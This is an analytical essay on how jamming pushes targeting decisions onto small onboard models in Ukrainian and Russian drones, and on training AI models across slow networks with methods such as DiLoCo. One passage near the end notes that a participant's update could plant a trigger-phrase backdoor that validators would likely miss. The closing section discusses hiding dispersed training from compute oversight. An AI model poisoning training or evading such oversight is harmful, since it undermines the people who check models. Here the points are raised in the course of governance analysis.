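The start-up Scout AI has tested a large planning model that directs smaller ones. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes how a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated it to models of about 10 billion on a ground vehicle and its drones. One drone then destroyed a truck without real-time human intervention. At 4 bits per parameter, the planner would need more than 50 GB and each smaller model about 5 GB, so only the smaller models could fit on a small drone. If the link fails after the drones receive their orders, they can continue the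 mission, but the planner can't update them if the situation changes.

A larger vehicle can help by using its own sensors and sending the drone the results. Wolfe quotes Mike Benitez of Shield AI saying that an F-35 or a radar plane could supply an uncrewed jet with its picture of the surroundings. Otherwise, Benitez said, "you're just going to have an unmanned F-35". Tracks of detected objects are small enough to send over even an old data link. The larger vehicle can also process the drone's own sensor data, but the drone then has to transmit far more data, which brings back the bandwidth problem.

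Computers on the ground can do this second job as well. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built SteelEagle, in which a drone uses a mobile network to reach a ground computer that handles vision, tracking and obstacle avoidance. This lets a light drone do things that its own computer can't, but the drone then depends on the link for obstacle avoidance, one of its most urgent decisions. A military version might use servers in a container near the front. Miller and Lohn warn that if an enemy destroys such a hub or cuts its communications, every device that relies on it loses its AI functions. The enemy may also be able to locate troops from their transmissions to the hub.

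Handing only the hard cases to a person uses the least data. Waymo's driverless cars work this way, requesting guidance from remote staff when they get stuck. Butler and colleagues imagine one person supervising fifty delivery drones this way. But a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop while it waits for an answer, as a car usually can. In war, hard cases will also tend to occur near defended targets, where jamming is probably worst.

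The small model also has to identify which cases are hard. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* cautions that the probabilities its models output are not yet true measures of confidence. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer won't send the case elsewhere for help, even over a perfect link.

### The weaker model gets the decision

When the link works, a drone can draw on a data-centre model or a person. When jamming cuts the link, any remaining decisions fall to an onboard model that fits in a few gigabytes. Limited bandwidth therefore shifts decisions to the weaker model. This matters little for keeping the drone level but a great deal for choosing a target, which requires the judgement of context that GovAI finds lacking in small models.

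Once the link is down, the large model isn't available, so the alternative to a small onboard model is a drone that goes home. The case for onboard autonomy therefore has to address the small model's own error rate. Evidence that a data-centre model can tell soldiers from farmers doesn't help, because that model won't be on the drone.

The small onboard model works from the full sensor data, while a large distant model may get only a compressed image or a short description. For some tasks, having better data could more than make up for the onboard model being weaker. A military could test this by giving the small model the full images and the large model only what a jammed link would deliver, then comparing their mistakes.

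Militaries can also give the weaker model easier decisions by having a person or a large model choose the target before the link fails, but this doesn't help with targets that appear later. Miller and Lohn point out that an adversary faces the same hardware limits but may tolerate more errors. A military that waits for a reliable onboard model may therefore face an opponent already using a less reliable one.

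## What drone forces did when their links were jammed

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of the claim that poor communications push decisions on board. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, as Steckler notes, and each jams the other's radio links. Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Most of them still do not pick their own targets, so jamming has left the two armies with alternatives. Between them, they tried at least six responses, and five of those leave the choice of target to a person.

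### How a pilot loses a drone

An FPV drone normally needs two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and one carrying video back. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a valuable target out to about 200 or 300 metres. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

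A portable jammer needs little power because it is close to the drone. If the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 250 metres from the jammer, the jammer is 40 times closer and can match the pilot's signal with 1/1,600 of the power. This affects the command signal the drone receives. The video receiver is with the pilot, probably too far away for a small jammer to affect.

The pilot can lose the video even without jamming, because the drone has to descend to hit something on the ground. Over perfectly flat land, an antenna five metres up can reach a drone about 50 kilometres away if the drone is flying at 100 metres, but only about 15 kilometres away if it is flying at two metres. Hills and buildings make both distances much shorter.

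A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes ten seconds to cross the last 250 metres to its target. In that time, a lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour moves about 170 metres. CSIS reports that even without jamming, pilots may face signal delays of two to three seconds.

In interviews with CSIS, pilots estimated that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. The failures include those from pilot error and bad weather as well as jamming. Since skilled pilots do so much better against the same enemy, jamming alone can't explain the low rate.

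Jamming can also affect weapons that have no operator link if they rely on satellites to navigate. One example is GMLRS, a rocket that steers itself by satellite and inertial navigation. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* relays research by RUSI, a British defence think tank, which cites data from Ukraine's armed forces. Nearly 70 percent of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025, according to that data. Electronic warfare played a significant part in the decline, though Russian air defences also improved over the same period.

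### Keeping the radio link

One response is to change frequency. The American company Skydio first supplied Ukraine with a drone that used fixed frequencies. Russian jamming cut the drone's communications and damaged the company's reputation. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that could resist jamming.

Frequent channel changes help because a jammer that can't predict the next channel has to spread its power over all of them. Suppose the pilot and a jammer 10 kilometres away, beside the target, transmit with equal power. On a single channel, the jammer's signal is stronger at the drone for the second half of the flight. If the radio hops among 100 channels, only a hundredth of the jamming power falls on the channel in use, and the jammer's signal is stronger only over about the last 900 metres. The pilot keeps control for most of the flight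 but still loses it near the target.

A reconnaissance drone has an easier job because it can work from a distance. Shield AI's V-BAT, which uses frequency hopping and a more powerful link, passed a Ukrainian test against seven jammers running at once. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back the position of a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets hit. CSIS based this account on discussions with the manufacturer. The aircraft also carried software for navigating without satellites, so the radio alone does not explain its success.

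A *relay drone* repeats the signals between the pilot and the attacking drone. From high up, it can pass signals over hills that would block a direct link. It also strengthens the signal by being closer to the attacking drone. At two kilometres, it delivers 25 times as much power as the same transmitter would at 10 kilometres. The pilot still receives the video and makes the decision, but the unit has to keep a second aircraft in the air, and CSIS found that relays were not always available or reliable.

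Satellite links can reach much further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a Russian foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300. A reconnaissance version with better optics and, reportedly, a Starlink satellite terminal costs around $5,000, which is reasonable for an aircraft that returns but high for one that destroys itself.

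Russia has also been putting people in control of some of its Shaheds, long-range attack drones that originally flew to preset coordinates. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026), a Ukrainian air force spokesman says operators have guided some of them towards cars and mobile air-defence teams.

All these links, even those that resist jamming, depend on equipment that an enemy can destroy. Bondar reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukraine uses to operate its drones.

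### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass cable as it flies, and light in the cable carries the commands and the video. There is no radio signal to jam, and hills don't block the link. Since the cable can carry far more data than a drone's radio, the pilot can have a clear picture all the way to the target.

The cable counts against the argument that jamming forces machines to decide, because it solves the jamming problem completely and gives the pilot more control than before, without AI. Steckler reported in August 2026 that a growing number of drones in Ukraine used it. RUSI's *Unshackling Training with Drones in the Army* adds that wire-guided drones are particularly hard to detect and track. They can fly low, or wait in long grass for a vehicle to pass.

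But the cable has to be as long as the drone's flight path. Bondar notes that its weight reduces how much explosive a drone can carry and how long it can fly. Each drone also needs its own pilot near the front, and the cable cannot reach targets hundreds of kilometres away. An army that wants longer range, heavier payloads or fewer pilots still has reasons to pay for software.

### Letting the drone finish the attack

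With *terminal guidance*, the pilot needs the link only until the drone is near its target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its version works. The pilot finds a moving truck on the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone.

The software doesn't have to identify what it is following. Bondar describes a simple Russian system on the Molniya that tracks a moving patch of contrast without classifying it, because the operator has already done so. Tracking is much easier than finding a target, and a cheap onboard computer can do it.

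CSIS reports that Ukrainian systems once recognised targets from 300 metres away but by 2025 averaged 1 kilometre in combat. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometre is still well outside a 300-metre jamming bubble around the target, and at 25 metres a second it has 40 seconds left to fly. If the link fails at the edge of the bubble, the pilot can't call off the attack during the last 12 seconds. The airmen in Pietrucha's story could not have steered a jammed drone away from the church.

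Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to the pilot, who may also be working from a poor picture. Many FPV drones still use low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable, and Steckler reports that units have reduced the resolution further to avoid detection. A camera that spreads 640 pixels across a 90-degree view puts only about two of them on a seven-metre tank 1 kilometre away, so the pilot needs zoom or has to fly closer to see what it is.

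Some long-range drones automate more of the route than the final approach. The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself. Long-range drones like it have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and some navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps. But CSIS found that the Lyutyi's final approach was still mainly manual, and officials would not say how the operator stayed in contact.

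### How much terminal guidance helps

The most widely quoted figures come from the CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Each target then requires one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

CSIS says that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. Soldiers who use the drones are well placed to judge, but some of the companies sell the software, and CSIS published no counts of launches and hits. Steckler's figures come from CSIS, so they are not independent confirmation. Success is also loosely defined, since operators expect to hit within a "reasonable" radius, which will probably damage a tank but may miss its weak points.

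CSIS also doesn't say which flights it counted. A pilot can switch on terminal guidance only after the drone reaches the target area and the pilot finds a target. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 fail before that point, and guidance succeeds for 75 percent of the remaining 60. That is 45 hits, or 45 percent of launches. If the 70 to 80 percent figure covers only drones that locked on, while the 10 to 20 percent figure covers every launch, the comparison greatly overstates how well guidance works.

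Guidance modules would lower the cost per hit even if they raised success rates far less than CSIS's interviewees said, so armies have good reason to buy them. If an unguided drone costs $500 and succeeds 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $300 module, the price Steckler gives for The Fourth Law's, brings the drone's cost to $800, which makes it cheaper per hit if it succeeds more than 24 percent of the time. At 75 percent, each hit costs about $1,070.

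Drone forces have been buying drones with onboard AI. In 2024 Ukraine began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By August 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, and the ministry wanted such software on every drone at the front. Bondar reports that all mass-produced versions of Russia's Molniya drone come with basic AI, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a much more expensive attack drone. The developers of the Tyuvik, another Russian drone, say it homes in by itself after operators determine the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

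The Ukrainian ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack, but its June 2026 description of some strike drones leaves this unclear. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the software recognises military equipment, automatically puts a tracking marker on a valid target, and then guides the drone into its dive. A person chooses the target if someone has to approve the marker before the dive, but the machine does if the dive follows automatically. Outsiders can't tell from the hardware which is the case, because the camera, the computer and most of the code could be the same either way.

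Recognition software also gives the enemy something new to attack, and Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian software compares an object's shape, surface and engine heat to tell real equipment from decoys. The stripes should matter less when a pilot picks the target, and they might help a simple tracker that follows contrast.

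### The V2U

Russia has probably gone further with the V2U, a propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Bondar judges that with this drone Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025.

Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) explains that an operator could fly the early version of the V2U manually over the mobile phone network, through a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems. In September, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who examines recovered drones, told Mezha that at least three had been found without a modem. Bondar reports that those from October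 and November had no external communication equipment.

Several claims about the V2U rest on much weaker evidence than the missing modem:

| Claim | Evidence | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can steer or recall the newer version | Several drones with no communication equipment | Observed in the wreckage |
| It navigates without satellites | A laser altimeter, a camera and stored images | Inferred from the parts |
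| It selects its own targets | A powerful onboard computer, reported recognition software and accounts of attacks | Inferred |
| V2Us recognise each other by the colours on their wings | Painted wings and accounts of formation flying | Inferred, as Bondar acknowledges |

A missing modem is very good evidence of onboard control, but it isn't enough to show that a drone chooses its own targets, because a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates may not have a link either. The evidence for target selection comes from what else is on board. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, one of the small computers described in the previous section, and the drone reportedly runs the object detector YOLOv5. Bondar says that it recognises things by contrast, shape and motion and doesn't classify them by meaning, although YOLOv5 normally labels each object. Whether or not it labels objects, a drone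 that has a camera and recognition software but no link is probably meant to find targets.

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable because they look so different from everything else. Military transport is harder to identify because both armies also rely heavily on civilian vehicles, and a van's appearance may not show whether it is carrying soldiers or parcels.

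The best-known incident took place in May 2025 in the village of Velykyi Burluk. According to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle in the air and then attacked. Bondar treats this as a sign that the drones selected targets autonomously and made decisions as a group. But the attack happened before the modems disappeared, so operators may have chosen the targets. Long War Journal is more careful, saying that if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may be unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its programmers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles.

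Civilian casualties also don't show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. DW's *Russia* verified seven drone attacks that harmed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Beryslav, and it was published in August 2024, months before the V2U's first known use in combat.

The evidence is better for an attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three people. The Insider, citing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators sent a drone to a particular petrol station, where it selected a target by itself. The sources include specialists who examined the wreckage. Some supporting evidence comes from other Russian drones, in which Ukrainian experts found Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for remote control. Researchers also found unencrypted data on a recovered computer, including images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the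 drone could attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was a Jetson Orin. The Insider does not say whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was a V2U.

The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone never reached one because it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. As far as anyone has reported, the three people died because people sent a drone to attack a petrol station and its steering failed on the way in, not because a machine misidentified them as soldiers. An operator watching live video might have seen the building, or the people, and turned the drone away.

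Bondar called the July attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Three months earlier, her report had said that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The two statements are consistent if the earlier victims were injured rather than killed, or if nobody could show that the drone had selected them itself. Either way, the July attack is the better-supported example.

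Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The physical findings are still fairly strong because they come from several wrecks. Claims based on video are less reliable. When the Russian manufacturer ZALA credited its Lancet with hitting a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a human pilot seemed to have flown the final approach.

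There is also no good count of how many V2Us fly without a link. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day, but he was counting the version with a modem.

### Why most drones still have pilots

According to Defense Daily, Bondar told a webinar in late 2026 that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention "remains short of its promise". This is compatible with her judgement of the V2U, because a drone with no link is fully autonomous in the sense that nobody can intervene, however badly it chooses its targets. Steckler likewise found in August that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement", and added that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot. The V2U appears to be an exception, but this is true of nearly every other system in the war.

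Poor performance seems to be a large part of the reason. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, from 26 November 2026, describes the Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret that can in theory find and shoot down attacking drones by itself. Its users rarely if ever switch on the autonomous mode, even though its targets are machines that arrive quickly, which should make autonomy easier to accept here than in most weapons. They told RUSI that the mode was immature and largely ineffective for lack of good training data, and that remote control by a person worked better. Drones that coordinate in groups haven't arrived on any scale either. The head of The Fourth Law, a company with an interest in promoting them, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

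Russia's choices show that jamming alone does little to determine how an army controls its drones. Against the same enemy, Russia removed the link from the V2U but gave operators live control of some Shaheds. A cable suits short flights, better radios suit drones that can stay away from the jammer, and terminal guidance suits a pilot who can see the target before the link fails. A drone that finds its own target is most attractive when none of these will work and the army can tolerate the mistakes.

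Ukraine would want much of its autonomy software even if every link worked perfectly. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central goal is to take its soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more soldiers. Autonomous features also cut training from many hours of flying to between 30 minutes and a day. But soldiers can still make the decisions when they are kept out of direct combat. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all remotely controlled by people.

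The United States is reorganising partly around the same kind of cheap drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous and robotic systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027, though Congress must authorise its creation.

After several years of heavy jamming, and with strong incentives to defeat it, Ukraine and Russia most widely adopted software that finishes an attack a person has already chosen. A supporter of autonomy can fairly reply that people still choose the targets only because the software isn't ready, and better software could well change what armies buy. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan towards full autonomy, and CSIS says that other Ukrainian companies are taking a similar path. In an October 2026 interview, *Kateryna Bondar* (Sharashenidze, 2026),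 Bondar named drones that can work without a link to their operator as a possible advantage for Ukraine.

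## Computing spread over slow networks

Engineers who run civilian computer systems spread over several places also have trouble with network links, although the links aren't jammed and their failure is seldom deadly. These engineers have worked out quite precisely what a group of machines must give up when the machines can't exchange messages, and how long each can work alone before the results suffer.

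### What a split network rules out

In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured that no web service can guarantee three things at once. *Consistency* means the service responds as if a single computer held the data, so once a change has gone through, anyone who reads the data will see it. *Availability* means every working computer in the service answers every request. *Partition tolerance* means both guarantees hold even when the network splits into groups that can't reach each other. Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture in 2002 in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Engineers call it the CAP theorem, after the initials of the three properties.

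The proof is short and can be shown with a shared map. Suppose two groups of rescue vehicles use one map after a flood, and a hill cuts the radio link between them. The northern group finds that a bridge has collapsed and marks it closed. A driver in the southern group then asks for a route. The southern computers have received the same messages as if nobody had marked the bridge, so no program running on them can tell the two situations apart. The computers can either show the bridge as open, which breaks consistency, or show nothing, which breaks availability.

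*The CAP theorem*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, warns that people usually misread the theorem as "pick any two", but designers can't choose whether the hill blocks the radio. While the link works, the map can be both current and available. Designers have to choose between old answers and no answers only when the link fails, and they can choose differently for different questions. An old answer about where the fuel depot is will probably do, but an old answer about the bridge may not.

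It also helps if a vehicle can detect that its link is down. Gilbert and Lynch show that computers without clocks can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so they can't guarantee consistency even when the network works. Timers fix this if messages arrive within a known time or not at all. If that time is two seconds and processing takes one, the central computer's reply should reach the vehicle within five seconds of its request. If it doesn't, a message was lost, and the vehicle can show its last known map, ideally with a warning.

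Once the link returns, the groups can agree again within a fixed time, but they may agree on something false. In one scheme that Gilbert and Lynch describe, a central computer numbers changes in the order they arrive. Suppose that computer is with the northern group, which marked the bridge closed at 10:30. The southern group crossed the bridge at 10:00 and marked it open, but the hill blocked that report until 11:00. Because the older report arrives last, it replaces the newer one, and every vehicle's map now shows the collapsed bridge as open. Timestamps from synchronised clocks would prevent this particular mistake.

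### Why AI training normally needs fast links

Training a large AI model across several sites raises the same choice on a much larger scale. Companies have started joining data centres across regions because one site may lack the power, cooling or space for all the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

In ordinary training, many copies of the model each process a different batch of text. Each copy computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per parameter indicating how to change it to reduce the model's errors. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, the copies exchange gradients at every step and all apply the same update, so they stay identical. One slow machine therefore delays all the others.

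For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a gradient is 20 GB. According to Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered computers, links inside a single cluster can reach 800 Gbit/s, fast enough to send the gradient in 0.2 seconds. A 1 Gbit/s link would take 160 seconds. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, over the internet at about 23 seconds per step, so exchanging full gradients over a 1 Gbit/s link at every step would have left the chips idle for almost 90 percent of the run. Exchanging updates only every 500 steps would reduce the average transfer time to 0.32 seconds per step.

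### DiLoCo's two loops

The difficulty is that 500 steps apart make the copies different. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is Google DeepMind's method of bringing them back together. In its inner loop, each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using a standard optimiser called AdamW to turn gradients into parameter changes. In the outer loop, the sites combine their changes. If θ_old is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round and θ_m is what site m has at the end, the average change across M sites is

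Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

A second optimiser uses Δ in place of a gradient to update θ_old. Every site starts the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. Plain averaging would lower it by 0.15, to 0.85. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction speeds up. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later Google paper, notes that this produces a much better model than plain averaging.

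In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) first tested the method with eight workers on a public collection of web text. It performed as well as training in which workers synchronize at every step, while communicating 500 times less.

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but not the peak bandwidth, since every site still sends its whole update at once and waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. If the 10-billion-parameter model had 20 fragments, each site would send a 1 GB fragment every 25 steps, and sending it would take eight seconds, well within a single 23-second step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that this method, together with rounding each number to 4 bits, reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold.

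Model quality falls as the number of sites grows. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measured how DiLoCo behaves at different scales. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single site to match its quality, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

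### The largest runs

The best-documented large training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, the software sent only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. That took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every change at 32 bits. The software kept what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's changes.

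Lidin and colleagues report that each 20 minutes of training needed only 70 seconds of communication, with downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s and uploads to 110 Mbit/s. These figures are hard to reconcile because a compressed update for this model is about 2 GB, and downloading 20 of them at 500 Mbit/s takes over ten minutes. The limits would match the reported 70 seconds much better if they applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips.

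Lidin and colleagues also ran the same tests on several models. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers on two of those tests. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
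| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Consilience's MMLU score is no better than random guessing among four options, so a high parameter count is poor evidence that a distributed run worked. Covenant-72B is competitive with the two models trained on single clusters, but the data and training recipes differed too much to isolate the effect of the slow links. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the best models of 2026.

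Covenant-72B may not be the largest model trained over slow networks. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections, with communication 357 times as efficient as the standard method. The company said it was retraining the model in public and promised to release the parameters and benchmark results, which would let others check the model's quality.

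Companies with their own data centres can train much larger models. NVIDIA reports splitting the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of single-site speed.

### Carrying on without the others

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes this work in terms of the CAP theorem. Lockstep training puts consistency first, which makes it fragile. Google's researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. Lockstep training spent only 58 percent of the computing time on useful work, even when it could drop the affected chips and resume.

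The researchers then divided the chips into eight groups that trained independently and sent fragments to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser merged whatever it had received, giving more weight to groups that had processed more text. The share of time spent on useful work rose to 88 percent. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on tests with images, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for lockstep training.

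Not waiting at all, however, made the model worse. In another experiment, the eight groups ran on chips of different speeds. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the model averaged 37.6 on image tests, but the chips did useful work only 84 percent of the time. When it merged as soon as one group reported, no time was lost, but the score fell to 25.7. The researchers then had the synchroniser wait up to about one training step for slower groups while the chips kept working. This raised the score to 37.0, still with no time lost.

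Newer methods do without the central synchroniser. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine exchanges small parts of its model directly with other machines. When bandwidth is scarce, sending fewer numbers to more machines works better than sending more numbers to fewer machines. Training also keeps most of its speed when links slow down temporarily.

### Training on data that can't be sent

DiLoCo is a variant of an older method from *federated learning*, which lets devices train a shared model without sending out their data. A server sends each device the current model, each device trains it on local data and returns only the changes, and the server averages these changes to update the model. The data may have to stay on the device because it is private, as with hospital records, or because it is too large to send over the link.

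Federated learning, in which devices send model updates instead of raw data, saves bandwidth only when the model is small compared with the data. A camera recording compressed video at 5 Mbit/s produces 54 GB a day. An update to a small image detector with 10 million parameters, at 2 bytes each, is 20 MB, or 2,700 times less. But an update to an 8-billion-parameter language model is 16 GB, far more than the text most organisations write in a day, although it may still be worth using federated learning for privacy. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) surveys attempts to extend federated learning to language models on small devices.

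Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells federated learning to militaries, told TechRadar how the company handles footage that can't leave a site. Software picks out the frames that would improve the model most, such as those with unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. The site retrains the model and tests it, sometimes by running it alongside the current one, before an operator approves it. Scaleout avoids retraining on a vehicle during a mission because nobody could check the new model before it was used.

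Sites that lose contact miss updates to the shared model. A camera station cut off since summer may still run a model trained without images of snow, although the shared model has since been trained on them at other stations. The station's own updates also become less useful. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 0.8 and the shared value is 1.0. A station goes offline and correctly calculates that the value should fall by 0.2. If the other stations make the same correction in the meantime, applying the late update lowers the parameter to 0.6, which is as far from the best value as it was at the start.

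A faulty or malicious participant can do more damage, because the average includes every update. If 19 updates are of size 1 and the twentieth is of size 1,000, the twentieth determines almost all of the average. To prevent this, the organisers of Covenant-72B, which was open to anyone with suitable chips, rescaled updates by their median size. A validator also measured whether applying a participant's update reduced the model's errors on sample text. If an update helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, this counted as a sign that the participant had not done the assigned work and had perhaps copied someone else's. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 were accepted.

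These checks are good at catching laziness and crude sabotage. They would probably miss an update that improves the model on ordinary text but also trains it to misbehave when a rare phrase appears, since a small random sample is unlikely to contain the phrase. Covenant-72B's organisers could at least inspect the training text, because they had supplied it. In federated learning, the central party never sees the data, so it can't check whether somebody mislabelled it or planted something in it.

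### Does dispersed training weaken oversight of AI?

Many proposals for government oversight of AI development rely on the amount of hardware that training needs. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that advanced AI takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can acquire or use without being noticed. The chips may be easier to hide if developers can scatter them, and governments could then lose track of AI development as well as the data.

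*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two often-confused terms: distributed training, in which one developer coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their computers without a central coordinator. Both make it easier to split a large run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees how big it is. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic for an inspector to notice. With fully decentralised training, a government would also have nobody it could order to stop. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes a related point about laws that apply above a set amount of computing.

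Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, called such fears overstated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They pointed out that only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power to train leading models, even if they combine several sites, and that governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Kryś and colleagues partly agree. They expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because training with less communication doesn't reduce the number of chips needed and may increase it, since quality falls when training is spread over many sites.

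*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrict AI development, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that combining several detection methods makes it highly unlikely that illicit distributed training could stay secret. MIRI has a stake in this conclusion, since the agreement it wants would be worth little if cheating were easy.

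The evidence so far supports Heim and Pilz. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest models of the time. Covenant-72B is in the same range, at roughly 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. The computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, so decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because decentralised projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

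Covenant-72B is also a poor example of training that nobody can stop. Anyone could take part, but a court order to either of two companies could have interrupted it. One company ran the training and adjusted its settings along the way, and the other, the large American firm Cloudflare, rented out the storage that every update passed through.

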